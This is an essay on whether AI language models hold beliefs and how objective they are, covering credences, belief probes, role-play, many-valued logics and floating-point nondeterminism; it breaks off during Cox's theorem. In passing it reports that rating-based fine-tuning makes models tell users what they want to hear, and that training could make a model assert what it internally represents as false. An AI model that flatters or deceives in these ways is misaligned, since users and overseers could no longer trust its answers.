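# Objectivity, Uncertainty and Falsehood in the Beliefs of Advanced AI Systems

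## What it means for a machine to believe something and to be objective

How objective an artificial intelligence (AI) system is depends on whether its beliefs reflect only how the world is, or also its training, its starting assumptions and the values of the people who built it. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Philosophers have argued about belief and objectivity for centuries, and mathematicians have worked out how a reasoner should handle uncertainty and which questions a given set of axioms leaves open.

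Suppose someone asks a language model four questions. In what year did a small town, whose history the model has only partly learned, receive its charter? Is an open conjecture in number theory true? Is Beethoven better than Berlioz? Is it permissible to harm an innocent person to save five others? A fluent model can answer all four in the same even tone, which hides how different the questions are.

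Suppose the year a town received its charter appeared only once or twice in a model's training text, and the model retained it imprecisely. The model is then uncertain about a settled fact. If it answers 1284 and the year was 1248, it has also stated a falsehood. The model is uncertain about an unproven mathematical conjecture too, but so is every mathematician, and a better memory would not help.

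A question is subjective when its answer depends partly on who is answering, which is different from lacking the records to settle it. Two statements from *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 2003) show the difference. Jaynes believes both, but he imagines a reasoning robot that may at first consider only propositions that have an unambiguous meaning and must be either true or false. The first statement is that Beethoven and Berlioz never met. Their lives overlapped by 24 years and Berlioz's memoirs mention no meeting, though probably nobody could now settle the matter for certain. The robot may still consider this statement, because the two men either met or did not. The second is that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's. Jaynes withholds this one from the robot for now, because "better" leaves the standard open and each listener supplies their own.

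People disagree about whether the fourth question, about the innocent person, is subjective like the one about Beethoven or objective like the one about the conjecture. Many would call it subjective, but some philosophers hold that moral questions have objective answers. Disagreement does not make a question subjective, since historians also disagree about dates.

### Belief, credence and assertion

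The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be true. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that a mug is on the desk, and they need not be creeds or considered opinions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science emphasizes how beliefs explain actions. For example, Sydney's walk to the fridge makes sense because she wants a beer and believes there is some in it.

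Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, apply this to machines by comparing beliefs to hard drives. Some hard drives have spinning metal platters and others have silicon chips, but both are hard drives because of what they do for the computer. Likewise, a state is a belief in a proposition if it disposes its owner to reason and act in ways that would make sense if the proposition were true. So a belief is a state that represents something as true and that the system uses in reasoning and action. On this definition, a machine can have beliefs without any feeling of conviction, which some readers will find too generous.

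Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1, and is different from a belief about probabilities. In an example from *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France believes this very strongly. They need not hold the odd view that Paris has a 99% chance of being in France.

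An assertion is what a system says, which can differ from what it believes. Truthfulness, which is saying what is true, is therefore different from honesty, which is saying what one believes. If the correct answer is 1248, a model that believes it is 1284 and says so is honest but untruthful. If the same model said 1248 in order to mislead, it would be dishonest but accidentally truthful. Honesty also applies to strength of belief, so a speaker can honestly say "I am certain" only if its credence is very high.

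### How a language model comes to answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines how a language model works. The model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Many layers of computation then process these lists, carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the developers adjust its internal numbers slightly to make the real continuation more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. In the second stage, fine-tuning, people rate different answers to the same prompt, and training by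 reward makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that is rated highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models more conversational and better at telling users what they want to hear.

Neither stage of training directly rewards truth. Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, and Lopez-Paz (2026) stresses in *Against All Likelihood* that probable text can be false. Ratings reward answers that raters like, and the raters may not value accuracy or know the right answer.

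### Four senses of "objective"

People who call a belief objective may mean that it is accurate, that it doesn't depend on the believer's wishes and values, that everybody with the same evidence would share it, or that it stays the same when the point of view changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* makes similar distinctions for science. It treats faithfulness to the facts, the absence of value commitments and freedom from personal bias as separate ideals, and several of them as questionable or unattainable.

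The idea of changing one's point of view owes much to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979) treats objectivity as first of all a method. A thinker steps back from her present view of something and forms a new one that is partly about the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new one can correct or confirm. For example, one person may find a room warm while another finds it cold. Each can step back and treat the sensation as an effect of the air on a body that has just come in from the snow or out of a hot bath. The temperature of the room then explains both sensations. The thinker can step back again, and sometimes reach a more objective view by doing so.

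According to Nagel, physics came from repeatedly stepping back from how the world appears to us. People first saw that their perceptions were caused by things acting on their bodies. They then saw that the properties responsible also affect other objects and exist when nobody perceives them, so these properties need not resemble the way they look or feel. Finally, they tried to describe the properties without mentioning any kind of perceiver. A creature with none of the human senses could understand the resulting description if it was rational and could follow the mathematics. Never having felt warmth therefore does not by itself prevent a machine from understanding thermodynamics.

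Nagel also thinks objectivity has limits, and he warns that "not everything is better understood the more objectively it is viewed". His main example is conscious experience, where the point of view is part of what one is trying to understand. He calls it false objectification to leave that point of view out. A system could make a similar mistake with the question about Beethoven if it replaced "better" with a count of concert performances without saying so. Its answer would be very detached, but it would be answering a different question.

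In *Invariances* (2001), Robert Nozick tried to define objectivity precisely. He noted three marks of an objective fact: people can reach it from different angles, they can come to agree on it, and it holds regardless of what anyone believes or hopes. He proposed that one property underlies all three, namely that an objective fact is invariant under all admissible transformations, meaning it stays the same through every permitted change of viewpoint.

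His showpiece comes from Einstein's special theory of relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about how much time passes between two events and about how far apart the events are. They agree about the spacetime interval, which combines the two:

ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

Here dt is the time between the events, dx, dy and dz are the distances in the three directions of space, and c is the speed of light. Suppose one observer measures 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds between two flashes (a light-second is the distance light covers in a second, so c is 1 in these units). The squared interval is 25 − 9 = 16. A second observer travels from one flash to the other at three fifths of the speed of light. For her, both flashes happen at the same place, 4 seconds apart, so the squared interval is 16 − 0 = 16. A third observer, moving at the same speed in the opposite direction, measures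 8.5 seconds and 7.5 light-seconds, which gives 72.25 − 56.25 = 16.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, thought that Nozick had confused dependence on a frame of reference with dependence on a mind. The 5 seconds depend on a frame of reference, but they are a public fact that doesn't depend on anybody's mind. Lopez-Paz follows Nozick in calling an object's length subjective because it changes with the observer's motion. McGinn seems right that this stretches the meaning of "subjective", since a clock would still register the time with nobody near it.

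Another objection is that invariance is too easy to satisfy. *Objectivity as Independence* (Reutlinger, 2021) points out that Reutlinger's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but that doesn't make them objective. The paper therefore specifies what must stay the same and across what range of alternatives. Evidence is objective when it would have been the same if a different scientist had gathered it or if the scientist had used a different method, and when there is no sign that the match was a fluke. Likewise, a claim that an AI system's answers are invariant means little unless it specifies the changes, such as a new wording, another language, or a user who professes the opposite politics.

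The four senses often occur together, which is presumably why one word covers them all, but for any two of them, a belief can be objective in one sense and not the other. A belief can be accurate without being free from wishes, as in McGinn's example of a scientist who has rigged a man's brain so that he only ever wishes for what is already so. The man believes whatever he wishes and is right every time, but he is still a wishful thinker. People can also agree on a belief that is inaccurate, because the evidence misleads everyone. Suppose a whole jury concludes that Jones is guilty because his fingerprints are on the murder weapon, but he is innocent and left them when he used the knife in his kitchen. The case of the flashes shows that a belief can be accurate without being invariant, since "5 seconds apart" is correct for one observer and wrong for another.

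People whose beliefs are free from wishes can still disagree. Two forecasters with no stake in an election may start from different credences, read the same polls, and still differ afterwards. A belief can also be free from wishes without being invariant. The person who finds the room cold has no wish in the matter, but somebody else would find it warm. People can also agree on something that isn't invariant. A crew aboard the third observer's spacecraft would all read the same instruments and agree on 8.5 seconds, but they would have to give up that number if they changed ships.

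Having no feelings does not make a machine objective, though people often say it does. At most, it frees the machine from wishful thinking, and it may not do even that. A model whose training rewarded answers that people like tends towards welcome conclusions. This tendency can bias its answers as a wish would, even if the model has no desires.

### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some researchers doubt that a language model has anything these standards could apply to. They argue that a bare language model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Similarly, a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Whether it does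 is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

One can find out what people believe by offering them bets, or by paying forecasters under a rule that makes it profitable to state their real credence. These methods don't work on a language model, because it cannot collect winnings. But researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. They usually use a probe, a small separate model that reads only the language model's internal numbers as it processes a sentence and estimates whether the language model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for the representation a probe picks out: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

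Accuracy requires that a probe's readings be mostly right about things the model ought to know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. If true beliefs played no part in the model's success, there would be little point in speaking of beliefs. But a probe can easily score well without detecting truth in general. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that scored well on plain statements of fact. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had seen some negated sentences in training. The probes had therefore not found a general marker of truth. More negations in the data would fix this fault, but a probe could still track some other property that coincides with truth in the data. For example, being "true and easy to verify online" coincides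 with being true on any list of settled facts that a researcher is likely to draw up.

Coherence concerns how a probe's readings fit together. A probe that finds belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should find belief in the two joined by "and", in either order, and disbelief in "Paris is not in France". This test doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system must not deny both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence is too weak to be the only criterion, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe it" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "it is true". Today's models fall short even of coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact probabilistic coherence and treats the shortfall as something to measure.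 It also separates how strong a belief is from how stable it is among the model's other beliefs, a difference that a test of single answers would miss.

Uniformity requires one way of marking truth across subjects. A marker that worked for the sizes of numbers but failed for the locations of cities would not meet this requirement. Marks and Tegmark found that the internal direction separating true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity and expect results to improve with better instruments.

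The criterion of use requires the model to draw on the representation when it works out what to say. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers at least some protection, it was using the belief. This kind of test needs care, because a dishonest model can use the same true beliefs as an honest one to give different advice.

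These criteria are hard to apply to most of the four questions at the start. Checking accuracy requires statements whose truth is beyond dispute, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as that humans have free will or that Keynesian economics is broadly correct. The question about the charter meets this requirement if somebody finds the document, but the questions about the conjecture, the two composers and the innocent person do not. To find out what a model believes about those three, a researcher must calibrate the probe on easy facts and assume that it works there too. Uniformity would justify that assumption, but the evidence so far does not.

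Behaviour may be a better guide to belief than Herrmann and Levinstein expected in 2024. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. It predicts the responses of highly capable models well enough that they find it useful to describe these models as holding beliefs, and predictability broadly rises with capability. This is evidence that the description is useful to an observer, and a philosopher who thinks belief requires more than a predictive pattern could accept it and still doubt that the models have beliefs.

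### Truth as the standard of belief

Hofweber and colleagues, a philosopher and three computer scientists, roughly agree. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but this doesn't make the states beliefs, because there are other ways of representing, such as imagining. Someone who imagines he is head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if he isn't, but someone who believes it does, even if the belief makes him a more confident cook. Belief differs from other ways of representing because its standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

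On this account, pre-training alone does not give a model beliefs, even if the model contains a detailed and largely correct picture of the world. Its internal states are there to help it predict text. A false picture might be simpler than the true one and serve that purpose better, and then it would meet the only standard that applies. Fine-tuning can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, the internal states gain a further purpose, and truth can become part of their standard. Hofweber and colleagues allow the same for a model that receives input from a camera, and for one whose builders chose its training text because it was true, but text that merely happens to be true is not enough. They conclude that such models "might well have beliefs".

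They concede that raters reward what the raters believe is true, which is the weak point of the argument. A second difficulty is that if a state gets its purpose from the process that shaped it, human beliefs may not have the purpose of tracking truth either, since natural selection did not select for truth itself. The obvious defence is that tracking truth became the purpose of human belief because it aided survival. But then tracking truth could also become the purpose of a pre-trained model's states because it aids prediction, which makes the distinction between the two stages of training less clear.

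Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to read a credence off a model's word probabilities. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every affirmative reply, and divide by the total for affirmative and negative replies together:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the probability of assent and ds(p) is the probability of dissent. If the model gives 0.6 to various forms of yes, 0.2 to various forms of no and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The definition is simple and applies to any proposition, but it defines belief by what the model asserts. If training had taught a model to say yes to something it internally represented as false, the model would count as believing it, and the definition would largely fail to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones. This is a strong reason to examine the model's internal workings as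 well.

### The objection that a model only plays characters

A language model can write as a flat-earther in one conversation and as an astronomer in the next. Several writers, notably Murray Shanahan, therefore describe what it does as role-play. Delivering Galileo's lines does not make an actor believe that the Earth moves, and the polite assistant that answers most questions may be another role the model plays.

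*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's character as a set of scores on measurable traits, such as truthfulness. The character is consistent to the extent that these scores vary little from sample to sample. The paper uses syllogisms to test whether a model's beliefs are coherent. For example, a model that affirms that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also affirm that blackbirds have wings. Models displayed more or less accurate and coherent beliefs in this behavioural sense. In one family of models, versions fine-tuned to follow instructions scored about as well as those without this fine-tuning. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that the second stage of training can turn mere representation into belief, tests like these may not detect the change.

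The strongest support for the objection is Ward and colleagues' finding that a model's truthfulness sometimes held steady through a conversation ("stationary") and sometimes followed what the model had already said ("reflective"), so that a truthful or untruthful start carried on. When truthfulness is reflective, it is hard to name one thing the system believes; one can only say what it asserts in a given role. The models they tested are now old, and the proportions of stationary and reflective cases will have changed.

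But playing roles doesn't rule out having beliefs. Actors have beliefs of their own, and good actors use them. To play an ignorant man convincingly, an actor has to know what the man gets wrong. A model that can play both a flat-earther and an astronomer may keep track of the truth and depart from it on request, or it may have stored two unconnected ways of talking. The criteria of uniformity and use can distinguish these possibilities, because a marker of truth that persisted across roles and shaped what the model said in each would belong to the model rather than to any one role.

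### If the sceptic is right

Even if no present or future language model believes anything, Ma and Valton expect that most of what they say would still apply to "belief-like states", which resemble beliefs without being beliefs. If a system puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 75%, or rates a borrower as likely to default, the patient receives the same treatment and the borrower is still refused credit, whether the estimate is called a belief or a belief-like state.

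Most of the question about objectivity likewise still applies if machines have no beliefs, because we can ask it about their assertions. We can ask whether an answer about the charter is right, whether two systems with the same evidence agree about the conjecture, and whether a verdict on the innocent person shifts with the user's politics. Instead of asking whether a belief is free from wishes, we can ask how far the preferences of raters and developers steered the answer. But we can't ask whether a system is honest, meaning whether it says what it believes, unless it has beliefs. A sceptic who denies that it does must give up both the charge that a machine lied and the praise that it was sincere.

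## Whether binary hardware forces yes-or-no beliefs

People sometimes argue that a computer cannot be in doubt because it computes in zeros and ones. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The circuits of a digital computer work in two states, 0 and 1.
2. So everything the computer represents is a yes or a no.
3. So the computer cannot hold a doubt or take a middle position.

Computer circuits do have only two states, but it doesn't follow that a computer can represent only yes or no. Eight bits (zeros or ones) can form 256 different patterns, and a pattern has no meaning until someone chooses a format for reading it. The pattern 01010101 is the capital letter U in a text file and a dark grey in a black-and-white photograph, so two-state circuits can store shades between black and white.

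The mistake is to confuse three things: the bits in memory, the truth or falsehood of a statement, and somebody's credence in it. The town in the earlier example either received its charter in 1248 or didn't, but a model may have a credence of 0.7 that it did, and that 0.7 is encoded in bits that are each 0 or 1.

A reasoner can accept bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, and still be uncertain about nearly everything. Jaynes gives the example of a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The man either is a thief or isn't, but the policeman cannot deduce which. The man might be the shop's owner, who was on his way home from a masquerade without his key and took the jewellery to protect it after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. The policeman is still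 almost sure that the man is a thief. If such men turned out to be innocent every night, he would soon stop being sure, but the statement that this man is a thief would still be either true or false.

### How bits store a credence

The pattern 01010101 can also encode a credence. As a binary number it is 85, and a format might divide each such number by 256, which gives credences from 0 to 255/256 in equal steps. A machine with a credence of 1/3 would then store the nearest step:

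85/256 = 0.33203125

1/3 − 85/256 = 1/768 ≈ 0.0013

The rounding error is about an eighth of a percentage point. With 16 bits, the nearest step is 21,845/65,536 and the error is about 0.000005. The error with n bits is 1/(3 × 2ⁿ), so each extra bit halves it, and with 32 bits it is less than one ten-billionth. No evidence about a town charter could justify a distinction that fine. A machine can avoid the error altogether by storing the numerator 1 and the denominator 3 separately.

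This format cannot represent a credence of exactly 1, because its highest value is 255/256. A machine that used it could never be fully certain that a statement was true, which is roughly the opposite of what the argument predicts.

Bits can encode degrees of belief, but not every degree exactly. A number is computable if some program can print as many of its digits as anyone asks for. All fractions are computable, and so are √2 and π, so a digital computer can store any of them to any precision. Most real numbers are not computable. Every program is a finite string of bits, so all programs can be put in a list, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains every real number. A computer therefore cannot hold a credence exactly equal to an uncomputable number. This hardly matters for belief, because there is always a fraction as close to that number as one likes.

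### Logics with a third truth value

Binary hardware also doesn't commit a machine to bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* traces the strict form of this principle to Gottlob Frege, who recognized only two truth values, the True and the False. But according to *Many-Valued Logic*, by Marcos, Přenosil and Egré, even Frege accepted that a sentence about a fictional person may be neither. In 1920 Jan Łukasiewicz published a logic with a third value for what is merely possible, partly because he doubted that statements about an undecided future are already true or false. Vague words such as "old" gave later logicians another reason to add values.

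Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic of 1938 came out of the theory of computation. He wanted to reason about calculations that may never produce a result, so he added the value "undefined". If true is 1, undefined is ½ and false is 0, then "p and q" takes the lower of the two values, "p or q" takes the higher, and "not p" is 1 minus the value of p. Where both parts are true or false, the results are the same as in ordinary logic. The new cases are these:

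| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | undefined | undefined | true |
| false | undefined | false | undefined |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

"False and undefined" is false because the whole would be false whether the undefined part were true or false. The negation of an undefined statement is undefined.

Kleene's ½ follows different rules from a credence of 0.5. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. The credence that it shows heads is 0.5, and the credence that it either shows heads or doesn't is 1. If "heads" had Kleene's value ½, "heads or not heads" would also have the value ½. Kleene's rules calculate the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts alone, which is impossible with credences. The credence that two separate coins both show heads is 0.25, and the credence that one coin both shows heads and doesn't is 0, although every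 part has a credence of 0.5.

Binary computers already run Kleene's logic on a large scale. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, uses it for missing entries, as *How to reason with inconsistent probabilistic information?* (2020) mentions. For example, if a hospital has no birth year on file for a patient, a search for everyone "born before 1950 or not born before 1950" leaves that patient out, because both halves of the condition are undefined.

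### Two databases that disagree

Kleene's third value covers missing information but not contradictory information. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap asked how a computer should reason when its sources conflict. He used four values, which *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) explains as the different accounts a source can give of a statement. The value is True if the computer has been told only that the statement is true, False if it has been told only that it is false, Both if it has been told both, and None if it has been told neither. Two bits can store the value, one recording whether any source affirms the statement and the other whether any source denies it.

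Suppose a computer draws on two hospital databases about the same patient:

| Statement | Database A | Database B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | yes | no | Both |
| The patient's blood group is O | yes | no entry | True |
| The patient has a pacemaker | no | no entry | False |
| The patient is diabetic | no entry | no entry | None |

In classical logic, the conflict over the allergy would make every other conclusion unreliable, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The patient is allergic, so "the patient is allergic or has a pacemaker" is true, since an "or" statement needs only one true side. But the patient is also not allergic, so the other side must be true, and the patient has a pacemaker. The same steps would prove that the patient is diabetic.

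Belnap's logic blocks the elimination step. When the sources both affirm and deny the allergy, the denial no longer rules the allergy out, so nothing follows about the pacemaker, and the computer still answers that the patient doesn't have one. *Many-Valued Logic* explains the motive with a similar case. If two users contradict each other about one matter, the computer should keep its good information about an unrelated one. Belnap's companion paper, *A Useful Four-Valued Logic*, likewise argues that small inconsistencies in a machine's data should not lead it to irrelevant conclusions.

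This safety requires giving up elimination, which is usually a good way to reason. If someone's keys are either in her coat or in her car, and they aren't in her coat, then they are in her car. A computer confined to Belnap's logic cannot conclude this, even if no source disagrees about the keys. It could instead check the data for contradictions first and then use classical logic, but Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020) point out in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* that this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

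Some of Belnap's results are also odd. "The patient is allergic or diabetic" comes out as plain True, because one source affirms the allergy and no source denies both conditions. A doctor would surely want to know that the only support for this answer is a disputed record.

Four values are enough for one computer whose sources only affirm or deny. If several such computers report to a server, one may send it True and another Both, and the server needs a new value for that combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* gives 16 values for the server and 65,536 for the next machine in the chain. The rules about what follows from what stay the same even as the number of values grows.

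### Why None differs from a credence of 0.5

The value None means that the sources contain no information on whether a statement is true, whereas a credence of 0.5 is an opinion about the world. Suppose neither hospital database records whether a patient has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The value is None, but a sensible credence that the patient has the disease is about 0.0001. For the statement that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, the value is also None, and a sensible credence is 0.5. Someone with that credence should be willing to bet at even odds, but None alone doesn't imply any betting odds.

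A single credence can hide the difference between having no evidence and having evenly balanced evidence. Klein and colleagues keep the two apart by replacing the one number with four, for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and conflict, which always sum to 1. The claim that a coin known to be fair will land heads could get 0.5 for belief and 0.5 for disbelief. A claim without any evidence would get 1 for uncertainty, and a claim that one apparently reliable witness affirms and another denies would get 1 for conflict. The framework applies an ordinary probability measure to a set of possibilities that includes states where the evidence is missing or contradictory. A binary machine can store these four numbers as easily as one.

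### How hardware changes a model's answers

The hardware does affect what language models say, though in a different way from the one the argument predicts. Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and, separately, the position of the point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from an American AI company, illustrates the consequence with a format that keeps three decimal digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 is 1250, because the last two digits of 1253.4 don't fit. The order of additions then matters, even in the much finer formats that computers use:

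(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, so its answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end with the date of Feynman's birth. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so the two versions don't conflict about where he was born.

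The answers varied because the server was also handling other people's requests. A server processes many prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up long sums. The additions then happen in a different order, which changes the last digits. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls an incomplete explanation. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users can't control how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate speed test, a run that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a system for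 running language models, adopted the same approach.

Later work found the effect in smaller models too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one prompt whose answer changed from the 58th token onward when the model processed eight copies together, but not when it processed 32 or 128. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares a small model's choices at 32,640 steps when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens' scores were within 0.05 of each other. No choices changed when the model calculated with 32 bits per number instead of 16, and the same operation on Apple's hardware gave identical results whatever the batch. The variation therefore depends on how engineers implement the arithmetic and is not inevitable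 when using bits.

A tiny difference can still grow, since each token influences all the later ones. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a 16-bit format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With a 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. Nine points is fewer than three of the competition's 30 questions, and on a set of 500 problems the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

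If a model's answer depends on how many other people are using the server, it is not objective in the sense of invariance, because that number is irrelevant to the question. But this variation doesn't push the model towards yes or no. It appears where two continuations are almost equally probable, and a machine limited to yes or no could not represent such probabilities.

The way a model picks its words can hide a middle position. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, a model at temperature zero always says "yes". The same would happen on a machine whose circuits had ten states instead of two. The model can express its uncertainty by writing "probably" or "I don't know", though training that grades answers only as right or wrong discourages this.

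Making a model more decisive can also make it less accurate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to widen the gap between its top two tokens, regardless of which was correct. The share of its school mathematics answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but its accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on how wide a gap they required.

### Separate scores for truth, falsity and indeterminacy

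In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) attribute the suppression of doubt to a different part of the system, softmax. This last step of a language model's calculation turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities that sum to 1. They argue that this constraint makes it hard for a model to distinguish ignorance from paradox. They propose using neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache introduced in 1998. It gives each statement separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, each between 0 and 1, which need not add up to 1.

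They tested the idea on four older OpenAI models with five statements, such as "This sentence is false" and "The number of stars in the universe is even". Each model scored each statement five times, and in 66 of the 100 evaluations the three scores summed to more than 1, which they call "hyper-truth". This happened most often, in 19 of 20 evaluations, for the statement that lying to save an innocent life is morally right and wrong at the same time.

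The objection to softmax repeats the mistake about bits. Softmax makes the probabilities of possible next tokens sum to 1, but it doesn't limit the numbers those tokens spell out. The models in the experiment generated every digit through softmax and still wrote triples with sums above 1. Probability theory can also represent ignorance and conflict separately, since the four numbers of Klein and colleagues sum to 1 and keep the two apart.

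The figure of 66% is also less striking than it looks, because Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compare it with an incorrect chance rate of one half. Three random numbers between 0 and 1 sum to more than 1 in five cases out of six, or 83%. The models were below that rate, and a repeat of an earlier version of the study with models from five other companies found 84%. Models don't choose scores at random, so a comparison with the correct rate also proves little, but it does mean that the 66% is not evidence of a special tendency towards high sums. The models were also told in the prompt that a statement can be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at once, and that the scores need not sum to 1.

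The result about lying is hard to interpret because the statement itself asserts a conflict. The statement's average scores were 0.61 for truth and 0.47 for falsity, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache take to mean that the models found lying both right and wrong. But the scores measure how far the models agreed or disagreed that the case is a dilemma, so the models may only have been undecided about whether it is a real one.

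The ordinary format was better at separating ignorance from paradox, the distinction that motivated the proposal. When the models could set the three scores independently, average indeterminacy was 0.87 both for the number of stars, a case of ignorance, and for the paradox "This sentence is false". When they had to divide a total of 1 among "true", "uncertain" and "false", "uncertain" got 0.48 for the stars and 0.90 for the paradox. Five statements are too few to establish a general advantage, but these results don't support the claim that requiring the scores to sum to 1 hid the difference.

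The experiment shows that models can follow the format and that their scores vary with the kind of statement. But these scores are assertions, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache do not claim to have measured a quantity inside the model. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet connected the scores to performance on any task. A useful test would check whether a model that gives a statement a high indeterminacy score is also more likely to withhold an answer about it, or to change its answer when someone rewords the question.

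## Degrees of belief and the choice of a starting point

A computer can store almost any credence, but which credences should it have? If each body of evidence supported exactly one set of credences, two machines with the same evidence would have to agree, and their credences would be objective in the sense of being shared. The probability rules constrain how credences fit together and how they change with new evidence, but they don't determine which credences a machine should start with.

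### A robot that reasons about uncertain statements

Jaynes approaches the problem through a robot whose brain we are free to design, the same robot that he did not ask to compare Beethoven and Berlioz. It assigns a degree of plausibility to each true-or-false statement. People also respond to whether a statement is welcome, amusing or morally right, but the robot is designed to ignore these qualities, which keeps it free from wishful thinking.

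Jaynes then lists what we should want from the robot. He calls these goals "desiderata" and not axioms, because they don't assert that anything is true:

- Degrees of plausibility are real numbers.
- They agree with common sense in their direction. For example, if news makes A more plausible and doesn't change how plausible B would be given A, then "A and B" must not become less plausible.
- If the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way gives the same result.
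- The robot uses all the relevant evidence it has and ignores none of it arbitrarily.
- If the robot knows the same in two problems, apart from the labels on the statements, it assigns the same plausibilities in both.

The last goal matters most for objectivity. If it could be fully met, two robots that knew the same things would agree no matter who had built them. Jaynes believes that the rules of probability theory are the only rules for handling plausibilities that meet every goal on the list.

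### Cox's theorem

This belief rests on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. He concluded that any system of this kind is ordinary probability theory, perhaps written on a different scale, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius are two scales for temperature. On the usual scale, the rules are:

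P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The main step of the proof concerns three statements joined by "and". Let F be the unknown function that combines two plausibilities into one. The robot can combine the first two statements and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Both routes must give the same result, so:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

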